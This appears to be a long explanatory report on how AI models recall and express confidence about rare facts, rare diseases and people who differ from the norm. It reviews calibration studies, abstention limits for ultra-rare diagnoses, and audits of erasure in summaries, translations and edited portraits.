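Larger models store more facts. Encoding failures affected 85% of the facts in WikiProfile for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters but 23% for the one with 27 billion, and the leading models have almost none. Kandpal and colleagues forecast that rare facts would need a quintillion parameters. That now looks far too pessimistic, at least for Wikipedia, because with thinking, Gemini 3 Pro could recall roughly 79% of the facts from the least-viewed pages. The forecast extended a trend from one family of models, and developers have since changed the training data and methods as well as the size.

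In both the Gemma and GPT-4.1 families, larger models directly recalled a greater share of the facts they had encoded. The share rose from 6% in the smallest Gemma model to 47% in the largest, and was 49% for GPT-4.1-mini and 69% for GPT-4.1. Calderon and colleagues point out that recall failures also grew from 13% to 32% of all facts between the smallest and largest Gemma models, and conclude that size doesn't necessarily make stored facts easier to access. But the larger model had stored over five times as many facts, so it had many more that it could fail to recall.

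Increasing a model's size does not make its recall reliable. The leading models encode nearly all the facts in the benchmark but still can't directly recall a quarter or more of them. Newer models are not always better. GPT-5.2 directly recalled a smaller share of its encoded facts than GPT-5, which recalled a smaller share than GPT-4.1. Developers may be relying on thinking to make up the difference, but users who turn it off to save time or money will get the weaker recall.

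There is less evidence on whether size helps a model use the facts it has. TrapQA doesn't isolate the effect of size, because it compares models from different companies, not all of which publish model sizes, and varies only the amount of thinking. In the test of unusual anatomy, larger Qwen models did hardly better on atypical cases. The overshadowing law predicts that larger models will do worse, but it comes from small, artificial training runs. A team whose checks show that a fact is missing has good reason to try a larger model. If the current model already answers the probe correctly, the team should test the larger model on the failing task before paying for it.

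## Checking whether confidence falls on rare people, things and diseases

The checks in the last section diagnose errors that someone has already found. In everyday use nobody knows which answers are wrong, so any warning has to come from the model's confidence. A system can use *abstention*, declining to answer or passing the case to a person when confidence is below a threshold. This can catch these errors only if confidence falls on unusual cases.

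Researchers usually either compute a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer or ask it to state its confidence as a percentage.

### Two measures, and why to split them by popularity

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. If a model's confidence averages 80% in a bin but only 60% of those answers are right, the gap for that bin is 0.20. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

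*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Abstention depends mainly on this ranking, because a threshold keeps the answers with the highest confidence and drops the rest.

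Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about popular people and 50 of 100 about obscure people. The table compares two possible patterns in its confidence.

| Confidence | Measure | Popular | Obscure | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every answer | ECE | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% for popular people, 50% for obscure ones | ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

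In the first case, the model is right on 140 of 200 questions, or 70%, so its overall ECE is perfect, even though its confidence is 20 points too low for popular people and 20 points too high for obscure ones. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) warns that a perfectly calibrated model could similarly be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals.

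In the second case, calibration is perfect in both groups, but the overall AUROC is misleading. There are 140 × 60 = 8,400 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 4,500 of these pairs, all of which compare a popular person with an obscure one. Another 3,400 are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400 = 0.74. Confidence differs only between popular and obscure people, so it can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones within either group.

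Real models come close to this second case. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that models tend to rate their confidence as 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, whether the model knew the particular fact explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence. Claude's confidence followed fame and knowledge about equally, while GPT-4o's followed fame more closely. The problem also arises when each group is a single question. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), one confidence measure had an AUROC of 0.80 overall but only 0.58 when it compared attempts at the same question. The overall figure was higher because 99% of the pairs it compared came from different questions.

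A confidence estimator can detect errors almost as well on rare subjects as on popular ones. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes an estimator that reads a model's internal numbers as the model writes biographies. Its AUROC was 0.953 for the most popular subjects and 0.937 for the least popular. But such an estimator must be trained separately and needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

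### Popular wrong options in PopMCQ

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), Abdallah, Ali and colleagues tested how the popularity of wrong options affects a model's choices and confidence. Their benchmark, PopMCQ, has 12,210 multiple-choice questions from four existing datasets. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers for each question, and the researchers used a fixed rule to pick three of them based on Wikipedia page views. Each question has six versions. The first five keep the same right answer and change only the wrong options, and in the sixth, the right answer is "None of the above".

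The researchers ran all six versions on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, and that probability as its confidence. The table gives the correlation between whether the chosen option was right and how popular it was.

| Version | Wrong options | Mean accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three at random | 42.5% | −0.29 |
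| Popular trap | The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 43.8% | −0.88 |
| Gradient | One each of high, medium and lower popularity, all more popular than the right answer | 42.4% | −0.75 |
| Direct contest | The most popular one and two of medium popularity | 40.1% | −0.57 |
| Reverse | Three less popular than the right answer | 43.3% | +0.19 |
| None of the above | The most popular one and the two least popular | 14.5% | −0.48 |

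The models' accuracy was almost the same in the popular trap and the reverse version. If fame strongly attracted them, they should have done worst in the first and best in the second. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous options often have little to do with the question, which makes them easy to rule out. That could hide a real pull towards fame, but we can't tell from the averages whether it does. The reverse version also overlaps with the baseline, because the researchers reused baseline options when a question didn't have enough unpopular candidates.

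Much of the correlation follows from the test's design, so it can't settle the question. Every wrong option in the popular trap is more popular than the right one, so any error means choosing a more popular answer. A program that picked letters at random would also produce a strongly negative correlation, so it is hard to interpret the finding that the correlation barely shrinks in larger models. The headline figure, that models choose popular wrong answers 66% of the time, is the result for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on one dataset. That model's accuracy was 31% both in the trap and at baseline.

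Results from stronger models are better evidence that popular options lower accuracy. On 874 multi-step questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% at baseline, 58.7% in the popular trap and 67.3% in the reverse version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6%. The early reasoning model o1-mini fell from 70.1% at baseline to 64.5% in the trap. These are changes in accuracy, so the problem with the correlation doesn't affect them.

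Abdallah and colleagues also checked whether the models simply lacked the facts. Five open models answered the questions without any options, then were given the popular trap on only the questions they had got right. They got about half of those right. This looks like a failure to use a stored fact, as in the TrapQA test, but the multiple-choice format may be partly to blame. Gemma-2-9B scored 33.5% on the questions it had answered correctly without options and 33.6% on the full set, so it did no better on the questions it could already answer. A fairer test would also give each model those same questions with unpopular wrong options.

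A second check has a similar gap. About 29% of the errors in the popular trap were on questions that the same model got right in the reverse version. Since average accuracy was nearly equal in the two versions, models must have gotten roughly as many questions right in the popular trap but wrong in the reverse version.

### What happened to confidence

The models' confidence hardly depended on how popular their chosen option was. Average confidence stayed between 54% and 59%, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. The decline wasn't steady, since accuracy on the multi-step questions rose from 46% for choices of low popularity to 57% for medium, then dropped to 4% for high.

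The test itself partly causes the collapse at the top. Popularity is scored relative to the other options, so the most popular option in each question scores 1, and in most versions that option is wrong by design. Even a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions would look overconfident here, because it isn't told that the tester chose famous options as wrong answers. The results show that a confidence threshold would fail to catch these errors, but they don't show how overconfident the models are about popular answers in ordinary use.

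"None of the above" lets a model reject all three names on offer. When it was the correct answer, the models chose it 11% of the time (14.5% by the average in the table), less often than random guessing would. They chose the most popular name 34% of the time, which leaves about 27% for each of the two obscure names. Because all three names were wrong, this comparison is a fairly clean measure of how much a name's popularity attracts the models, and the effect is modest. The bigger failure is that most models hardly ever reject all the names, much as models in the anatomy test rarely answered "Unsure". DeepSeek-V2-Lite was an exception, choosing "None of the above" 68.6% of the time on the multi-step questions, compared with 3.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

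### Correcting for popularity

Abdallah and colleagues propose a correction called PopDebias, which treats a model's probability for each option as a product:

probability ∝ popularity prior × belief without the effect of popularity

To recover the second factor, the method divides out an estimate of the first. It begins by estimating a bias strength, *b*, from the model's confidence and the popularity of the options. A small set of questions with known answers, by default 10% of the data, teaches it how to make this estimate. It then gives each option a weight,

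weight = 1 − *b* × (option's popularity / highest popularity among the options)

and multiplies the model's probability by this weight. In an example from the paper, the right answer is C and *b* is 0.73:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Model's probability | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Weight | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Corrected probability | 22% | 27% | 30% | 21% |

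The answer changes from A to C. A final step moves all four probabilities towards 25%, which lowers confidence in C to 28%.

PopDebias raised mean accuracy in the popular trap from 43.8% to 75.8%. It also cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama-3-8B on one dataset from 0.194 to 0.064. But the right answer in the trap is always the least popular option, so a program could score 100% by always choosing that option without reading the question. Falcon-7B scored 26.5% in the trap, about the same as random guessing, and PopDebias raised this to 76.2%. The model is unlikely to have known all those answers already and missed them only because it favored popular options.

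The 7-point gain with random wrong options is a better guide to ordinary use, although the method is helped there too because right answers in these datasets tend to be obscure. In the reverse version, the method gained 2.5 points. Before adopting such a correction, a team should test it on questions where popular answers are right as often as they are in real use.

The method also needs a list of options that includes the right answer. When a model writes its own answer, the right one may not be among its leading candidates. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers that Mistral-7B gave to PopQA questions with at least 95% confidence. The median rank of the true answer's first token was 42, and about a third of the true answers were outside the top 100. For more common facts, fewer than 8.3% were outside the top 100. Lowering the probability of the most popular candidates would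 often just promote another wrong answer.

*Popular but Wrong* uses popularity only to correct the model's confidence figure, not to change its answer. The study covers six models, including ChatGPT, and three kinds of question: who directed a film, who performed a song, and where a basketball player was born. For each answer, the researchers counted the Wikipedia documents that mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer. They then trained a small network to use this count and the model's confidence to predict whether the answer was right.

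Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.265, or to 0.254 when the network also received the popularity of the subject and of the answer. Most of this fall was unrelated to popularity, since isotonic regression, a standard method that rescales confidence without changing the order of the answers, lowered the average to 0.305 by itself. Popularity did improve the ranking of answers. Adding the document count to a network that received only the model's confidence raised its AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877.

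The count helped least with basketball players, where typical answers were most common. Only 13% of ChatGPT's wrong birthplace answers were distinct, compared with about 80% for films and songs, so it was repeating the same well-known cities. Wikipedia seldom mentions a player and a birthplace together, even when the birthplace is correct, so there is little to count. A high count can also mislead, since it could wrongly raise confidence in Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace.

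### Confidence that ignores the subject

Stated confidence can be even less responsive than computed confidence. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) asked four models to recommend films, local businesses and toys, and to rate their confidence in each suggestion. Ravikumar gave the models 30 items from each user's history but not the catalogue, then checked whether each suggested item was in the catalogue.

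Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 for every combination of model and catalogue, while the share of suggestions that were in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. All four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys. For toys, Ravikumar also divided users by the popularity of an item they later chose. Mistral Large's suggestions were in the catalogue 52.1% of the time for users who chose more popular items and 28.2% for the rest, but its confidence barely changed, so its expected calibration error rose from 0.34 to 0.59. This is indirect evidence about rare items, because Ravikumar used the popularity of the item the user chose, not the item the model suggested.

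Setting a threshold on this confidence barely helped. Across 48 settings, it lowered the share of suggestions missing from the catalogue by at most 1.65 points, and in 18 settings it raised the share. Ravikumar attributes this to the models rating how good a recommendation was rather than whether the item was in the catalogue. If so, the wording of the confidence question needs as much care as the threshold. A prompt that referred to the catalogue improved the suggestions. For local businesses, it cut Llama's share of missing items from 12.9% to 1.5%. But it didn't make confidence reliable, since it lowered Claude's confidence from 67 to 53 while improving its suggestions.

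### A ceiling on accuracy for rare diseases

Sometimes the confidence score isn't the main problem. Suppose a model diagnoses *N* patients and is right about a share *p* of them. It gives its answer only for the share *c* where it is most confident, called the *coverage*, and passes the others to a specialist. It then answers for *cN* patients, and at most *pN* of those answers can be right, because it has no other right answers to give. Dividing one by the other gives

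accuracy on answered cases ≤ *p* / *c*

or 100%, if *p* is larger than *c*. Confidence can choose among right answers but can't create them. To reach a target accuracy τ, a model therefore needs *p* to be at least τ × *c*.

In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), Jiang, Fu and colleagues applied this limit to 2,000 records of patients with confirmed genetic diseases. They called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than ten people in a million. Each model received the patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and returned five ranked diseases with a confidence for each. The table shows how often the top-ranked disease was right for some of the systems, and its last two rows are explained below.

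| | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases | Ceiling at 10% coverage, ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.5% | 1.7% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6% | 4.3% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% | 46% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no thinking | 48.2% | 18.6% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, thinking | 49.5% | 22.4% | 100% |
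| Exomiser | 21.2% | 13.3% | 100% |
| The researchers' own ranker | 31.4% | 25.6% | 100% |

Of the eight small general models tested, Llama-3.1-8B scored highest on ultra-rare diseases. Out of 1,000 such patients, it would be right about 46. If it answered only for the 100 patients where it was most confident, and those included all 46 it got right, it would still be wrong about the other 54. A hospital that wanted 50% accuracy on the 10% of patients a model answered for could reject all eight models without looking at their confidence.

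The fall from about 40% to under 5% overstates the effect of rarity, because a few well-known diseases dominate the less rare group. Neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for 35% of that group's cases. When every disease counts equally, the small models score around 10% on less rare diseases and 1.3% to 4.9% on ultra-rare ones, a two- to sixfold fall.

Results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B show why each measure has to be calculated separately for rare cases. The model's stated confidence ranked its answers for ultra-rare diseases very well, with an AUROC of 0.905, but the ceiling still limits it to 43%. Its confidence was also far too high, with an ECE that rose from 0.42 on less rare diseases to 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. When the researchers computed confidence from word probabilities instead, AUROC fell from 0.79 on the less rare diseases to 0.36 on the ultra-rare ones. A threshold that worked for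 the less rare diseases would therefore tend to keep the wrong answers for the ultra-rare ones.

The DeepSeek models get enough patients right that the ceiling doesn't matter at 10% coverage. They were right 69% to 79% of the time on the tenth of ultra-rare patients where their stated confidence was highest. But the models often stated the same confidence for many patients, and these figures assume that every tie goes in the models' favour. With ties broken at random, only one of the three configurations still reached 50%.

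### The top score and the gap to the runner-up

The last two systems in the table are *phenotype rankers*, not language models. They compare a patient's findings with stored disease profiles and score every candidate. Clinicians use one of them, Exomiser, which normally analyses genetic variants as well. Here it had only the findings, and it ranks genes instead of diseases, so its accuracy isn't strictly comparable with the rest.

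A common way to decide when to trust a ranker is to set a threshold on its top score. This failed for Exomiser on patients with ultra-rare diseases. 228 of them tied for the highest score, so accuracy in the top tenth ranged from 0% to 4.3% depending on which of the tied patients were picked. When Jiang and colleagues used the gap between the first and second scores instead, accuracy in the top tenth was 29.0%, more than twice Exomiser's overall 13.3%. For their own ranker, accuracy in the top tenth was 45.8% using the top score and 81.0% using the gap.

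The gap works better because part of each score belongs to the patient and not to any one disease:

score of a disease = level shared by all diseases for this patient + fit of this disease

A patient with many recorded findings matches something in almost every disease profile, which raises all the scores. Subtracting the second-highest score from the highest removes this shared increase. For example, suppose the two leading diseases score 90 and 89 for one patient, and 40 and 25 for another. The first patient has the higher top score, but the second has the larger gap, 15 points rather than 1, because one disease clearly stands out.

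But the shared level can help decide whether the list contains a right answer at all. Jiang and colleagues tested this with a search system that matches scientific claims to research abstracts. The gap was better than the top score for judging whether the first abstract was relevant, but when they hid some of the relevant abstracts, it was the worst of three signals for detecting that nothing relevant was left. They also proved that you need cases with known answers to tell whether switching to the gap will help, because two systems can have identical scores but be right on different cases.

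The gap is also unsuitable for a chatbot's free-text answers. Computing it requires one system to score a fixed list of different candidates, but a chatbot's two most probable samples usually give the same answer.

The 81.0% figure is less reliable than the comparison behind it. The disease profiles and the patient records often came from the same publications, and largely from the same curator. The researchers removed the most direct overlap before calculating the figures above. Under a much stricter correction, the ranker's overall accuracy fell from 25.6% to 5.2%, and its accuracy for the top tenth by gap fell to 12.3%. Accuracy in the top tenth was still more than double the overall figure, but these levels are too uncertain to use for setting a clinical threshold.

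### Checks before setting an abstention threshold

The order of these checks matters, because an early failure makes the later ones pointless:

1. Collect cases with known answers and separate the rare ones from the common ones. Measure accuracy on the rare cases, with the model answering all of them. This is *p*.
2. Choose the coverage *c* and the target accuracy τ, and check that *p* is at least τ × *c*. If it isn't, a better confidence score won't help. The choices are a more accurate system, lower coverage, a lower target or a shortlist. Four of the eight small models passed this check when success meant having the right disease anywhere in the list of five.
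3. Decide what the threshold is for. To judge whether the first answer is right, try the gap to the runner-up if the system scores a fixed list. To judge whether any answer is right, also try signals that keep the shared level.
4. Compute AUROC for each signal on the rare cases alone, and count the ties. A signal that gives hundreds of cases the same value can't select a tenth of them.
5. Set the threshold on some of the rare cases and measure accuracy on others, keeping each person or disease entirely in one set or the other. Jiang and colleagues found that thresholds broke their promised error rate more often on diseases that were absent from the data used to set them.
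6. Check which cases the system answers. The gap never selected any of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, although the ranker was right about 19.4% of them, not far below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven findings.

The fifth check needs more data than most teams will have. Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80% accuracy at 10% coverage would take about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases, more than twice the number of records in their collection. Until such data exist, any threshold for these patients is an estimate, and a specialist should still review the answers that pass it.

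## Auditing what happens to people who differ from the norm

Rhiannon Morgan, of Bridgend, Wales, has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition that makes skin grow too fast and blister easily. An AI-edited photograph in her workplace newsletter showed her with smooth skin, without the redness or the hard skin on her hands. According to Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026), the newsletter had reportedly used AI only to rearrange its pictures. The design software company Canva replied that it does not retouch photos automatically and was looking into the case. Nobody has confirmed what caused the change.

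An audit of such cases checks whether an AI system preserves a detail that a person has stated or shown. The detail may be a nationality in an article, a pronoun, the spelling of a name or a missing forearm in a request for a portrait. The system received the detail, so the auditor only has to compare input with output.

Tech Times UK also describes a test in which BBC Wales gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences and the instruction "make this person normal". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences and left clothing and hair alone, while Claude and Meta AI refused. Gemini also refused when given a second photograph. The test gives a good idea of what these tools treat as normal, but it doesn't show that they would make such changes unasked, because the instruction asked for a change. To test that, an auditor should request an unrelated edit, such as a new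 background, and compare the skin in the original and edited pictures.

### What counts as erasure

Researchers often call the loss of such details *erasure*, though they use the word for several different things. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, reviewed nine papers on erasure by language systems and proposed a definition with six parts. Morgan's photograph fits it as follows:

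- The *target* is whatever someone believes the system erased, here the signs of her skin condition.
- The *object of analysis* is where the loss appears, here the edited photograph.
- The *base knowledge* is the information the output should reflect, here the original photograph.
- The *background conditions* are past patterns that the output should not repeat, such as the habit of retouching visible differences out of pictures.
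- The *alternative* is a better output, here the same photograph in a new position on the page.
- The *de-emphasis* is the way in which the output falls short of the alternative, here by smoothing the skin.

This definition covers much more than false statements. One of its examples is a news summary reporting that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting", when the article makes clear that police shot him. The summary is accurate but obscures who shot him. Whether that counts as erasure depends on a judgement about how the media usually report police violence.

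Overwriting is narrower and needs no such judgement. Liu and colleagues mention newspapers that described the Olympic diver Tom Daley as gay when his public statements at the time indicated that he was bisexual. Anyone can establish that error by comparing an article with his statements. Most of the papers in the review look for patterns across many outputs, but Liu and colleagues encourage researchers to consider cases where a single output is enough.

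For each output, an auditor can record whether the system kept the detail, left it out, replaced it with the typical one, or replaced it with something else. Leaving out a detail may be harmless in a short summary, so the auditor should count omissions separately. Suppose a system writes 1,000 summaries, mentions the person's nationality in 100 of them, and gets it wrong in 50. The error rate is 5% of all summaries but 50% of those that mention nationality. A developer could lower the first figure by making the system mention nationality less often, so a report should give both.

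### Names that override a stated nationality

The best-measured case is a summary that states the nationality a person's name suggests instead of the one given in the article. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues built the standard test for this error in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (2023). They replaced the subject's name in biographical articles with one associated with another country and left the other biographical details unchanged. For example, if an article about a German footballer now calls him Minh Nguyen, a model that describes him as Vietnamese instead of German has taken his nationality from his name.

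In *AdvSumm*, Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 71,763 articles with two small summarisation models, BART and Flan-T5. They also tried two ways of reducing the errors. *Back-translation* adds paraphrased training articles, made by translating the originals into German and back. Their own method, AdvSumm, alters the list of numbers that a model converts an article into before writing the summary. During training, it shifts these numbers slightly in the direction that most increases the model's penalty, then trains the model to write the correct summary anyway. This should teach the model to depend less on small features of the article, such as a name.

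| Wrong nationality, as a share of all articles | American | Asian | African | European | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.84% | 13.41% | 0.92% | 7.55% | 5.61% |
| BART with back-translation | 1.08% | 8.69% | 1.32% | 4.75% | 3.96% |
| BART with AdvSumm | 0.40% | 4.42% | 0.27% | 1.96% | 1.76% |
| Flan-T5 | 0.03% | 2.39% | 0.06% | 0.57% | 0.76% |
| Flan-T5 with AdvSumm | 0.02% | 2.33% | 0.16% | 0.38% | 0.72% |

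BART's overall error rate of 5.6% is a poor guide to the rate for any particular group, since its rate for Asian names was 16 times its rate for American ones. AdvSumm removed about two thirds of BART's errors but lowered its summary quality score from 43.5 to 40.0 on a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. It made almost no difference to Flan-T5, which did better without AdvSumm than BART did with it.

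The rates for the two models are shares of all articles, so that comparison can't show whether Flan-T5 keeps nationalities more faithfully or just mentions them less often. Both models are much older and smaller than current chatbots, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to newer systems. The test needs only articles and a list of names, so researchers can repeat it on those systems.

### Why the auditor should swap the details

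Counting how often men and women appear in ordinary summaries, without the swapping, can give a badly misleading measure of bias, as Steen and Markert (2023) show in *Bias in News Summarization*. In one collection of news articles, 62% of the gendered words were male. Steen and Markert wrote some very simple summarisers and scored them by how far the gendered words in their summaries departed from an even split, with 0 meaning no bias. A program that picked three sentences at random scored 0.15, while a deliberately sexist one, which picked sentences about men from sports stories and about women from family stories, scored 0.02.

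Comparing the summaries with the articles' own proportions helped only in part. The random program's score fell to 0.02 and the sexist program's rose to 0.10, but a third program, which did not use gender and simply took more sentences from sports stories than from family stories, scored 0.14.

Steen and Markert therefore made their own inputs. They produced 20 versions of each of 683 news documents, changing first names, pronouns and titles so that the same people were men in some versions and women in others. Across seven summarisers, including three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the odds that a summary mentioned a given person differed by at most 4% between the sexes. The bias appeared in content the models invented. In one case, a summary called a woman named Melissa Levin the company's first female executive, a claim the article did not support. When the same article used a man's name, the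 summary did not mention gender.

So it matters what an audit counts. One that checked only whether women appeared in the summaries would have passed all these models. Auditing details requires checking each claim about a person against the input.

### Balanced totals can hide unequal errors

Two recent studies count against the idea that models generally replace foreign names with English ones. *NameBERT* (2026) used 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose answer is a person's name. GPT-4o got 33.6% of them right, and the ethnic mix of its wrong names was close to that of the true ones. Accuracy varied between groups, but it was not highest for the English group, which was the largest.

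*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) examined names that models invented when asked who wrote an academic paper. The ethnic mix of these names closely matched that of the real authors, with a difference of between 0.031 and 0.035 on a scale from 0 (no association with ethnicity) to 1.

These are sound reasons to doubt a general drift towards English names. But both studies compare totals, which can match even when error rates differ greatly between groups. Suppose a dataset has 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and a system moves 90 people from each group into the other. The output still has 900 people in A and 100 in B, but the system has misdescribed 10% of group A and 90% of group B. An auditor has to follow each person from input to output to see this.

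Both studies also tested recall, so they give little information about names that the user has supplied. Errors in those names would be harder to excuse.

### Translations and transcripts

Translation is well suited to this kind of audit. Liu and colleagues recommend it for future work because the original text limits what the output should contain. The auditor needs sentences in which the original makes a person's gender clear and the translation has to express it, such as "The engineer finished her report". In Spanish the engineer must be either *la ingeniera* or *el ingeniero*, and since *su* means both "his" and "her", only the noun and its article can show her gender. A system that writes *el ingeniero* has changed her gender to the one more common among engineers.

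The matched sentence is "The engineer finished his report". The test also needs an occupation with the opposite association, as in "The nurse finished his report". Otherwise, a system that uses the masculine for everyone would appear to have learned that engineers are men. Errors towards the usual gender in both occupations suggest that the system is relying on its prior, while errors only towards the masculine suggest a grammatical default, which needs a different fix.

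This test should exclude sentences that don't give the fact being checked. Finnish, for example, has a single word, *hän*, for "he" and "she", so a system translating it into English may have to choose one without any evidence. It would be better to ask the user or offer both versions, but choosing one is not overwriting, because the original doesn't give a gender.

To test whether summaries keep a person's pronouns, the auditor can give the model three versions of the same article, using "he", "she" and "they" for the same person, and count how often the summaries keep each pronoun. "They" needs a manual check because it may refer to several people.

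A transcription system may replace an uncommon name with a common one, such as "Niamh" (pronounced "Neev") with "Eve". To test for this, an auditor can have the same speakers read the same sentences aloud with common and uncommon names in the same position, then separate errors that produced a more common name from garbled ones. Catherine and Katherine sound the same, so a spelling counts as a stated detail only if the system received it in writing, for instance in a list of the people at a meeting.

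Ordinary measures of transcription quality are nearly useless for this kind of audit. Getting one participant's name wrong all five times it appears in a 1,000-word transcript adds only half a percentage point to the share of wrong words.

### How quickly image failures change

Image generators used to ignore descriptions of unusual bodies and objects. Marcus and Davis (2024) recall in *Don't Ride This Bike!* that in 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 almost never followed instructions about the parts of an object. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2024) gave ChatGPT up to three attempts at each of 17 pictures and explained what was wrong after each failure.

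ChatGPT failed on 11 of the 17. When Davis asked for a rabbit with four ears, it drew two ears every time but described the rabbit as having four. When he asked for a violin with no bridge, it drew almost the same violin three times, each with a bridge. The accompanying text correctly described the strings as lying flat, but that description had no effect on the picture.

Davis (2025) repeated the tests eight months later, in a report with the same title. ChatGPT now failed on only four of the 11, along with one new item. It drew the four-eared rabbit and the violin correctly at the first attempt. Some remaining errors were still of the old kind, such as an aeroplane that had both its own wings and an eagle's when it should have had only the eagle's.

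These tests were informal. Davis judged the pictures himself, ran each item once, and used mostly animals and objects, so the tests do not provide an error rate for pictures of people. They do show how soon such results go out of date. Someone who read in 2024 that ChatGPT could not draw an unusual body would have needed to check again by the following summer. Any audit of images should therefore record the model and the date.

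A better model does not remove the pictures that earlier models made, however. *Does ChatGPT Discriminate Against Amputees?*, in the amputee magazine Amplitude, says that AI produces wildly inaccurate pictures of amputees and that stock-image companies sell them alongside real photographs without telling buyers which are which. People may go on using these pictures, and later models may learn from them.

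### Edited portraits

A model that edits a photograph has the person's face to work from, so its errors are harder to excuse than those of a model that draws a new image. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) edited 84 portraits with three open models: FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. The portraits covered seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups, with one person for each combination. Each portrait received 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. None of the instructions involved changing the person's race, gender or skin tone.

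Seo and colleagues look for two failures. In *soft erasure*, the editor returns a picture but hardly makes the requested change, for example by leaving out the wheelchair. In *stereotype replacement*, it changes the person's apparent race or gender without being asked. Two AI models scored all 5,040 results on five-point scales, and people scored a sample.

The editors lightened skin in 62% to 71% of the pictures, depending on the model. They did so in 72% to 75% of the pictures of Black and Indian people, 54% of those of East Asian people and 44% of those of White people. The editors also changed the apparent race in 14% of the Indian portraits, but only 1% of the White ones. The change was usually towards a lighter or more White appearance.

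The AI judges seem to have exaggerated the lightening. On a scale where 3 means no change in skin tone, their average scores for the three editors ranged from 3.46 to 3.64. People's averages for the same 500 pictures ranged from 3.18 to 3.22, which is only about a third as much lightening. People's scores still differed significantly between racial groups, so the evidence for unequal treatment is stronger than the evidence for the headline percentages. People also gave the editors lower scores than the AI judges did for carrying out the requested changes, so the judges probably missed some soft erasure.

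Each racial group has only 12 people, so its 720 edits are not independent cases, and one or two unusual photographs could shift the group's result. Seo and colleagues describe the figures as diagnostic evidence, not population estimates.

They also tried a repair on FLUX.2-dev, adding a description of the person's visible features, such as skin tone, eyes and hair, before the instruction. They report that this lowered the race-change score by 1.48 points for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian portraits and 0.06 for White ones. These reductions are hard to accept. They average 0.87 points across all seven groups, but the editor's average score started at 1.62 on a scale with a minimum of 1, so in a sample balanced by race it could have fallen by at most 0.62. The description may well help, but someone would need to repeat the measurement to know how much.

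Audit results also depend on the type of edit tested. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) tested 40 kinds of edit, involving hair, accessories and pose, and measured how much each editor changed things it wasn't asked to change. In almost all the models, the largest differences between demographic groups came from edits to hair. An audit that tried only new backgrounds or glasses could easily miss these differences.

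### Stereotyped and flattering portrayals

Some poor portrayals don't change any facts. A picture of a person in a wheelchair matches the request "a photo of a disabled person", so the problem appears only over many pictures.

Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, generated 119,680 pictures with 17 models and 352 prompts. Some prompts asked for people who were disabled, impaired, blind, deaf, deafblind, mute or mobility-impaired, while others did not mention disability. A program sorted the pictures into ten groups by appearance. Wheelchairs dominated two of these groups, which together held about 73% of the pictures of a "disabled person", according to a rough calculation from the published shares.

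Base rates don't justify that figure. Lichtenberg and colleagues cite American data in which 28.7% of adults have a disability and 12.2% have a mobility impairment. Fewer than half of disabled adults therefore have a mobility impairment, and not all of those use a wheelchair. The models seem to have turned a common association into a near-universal one, much as post-training can turn a modest preference into a fixed answer.

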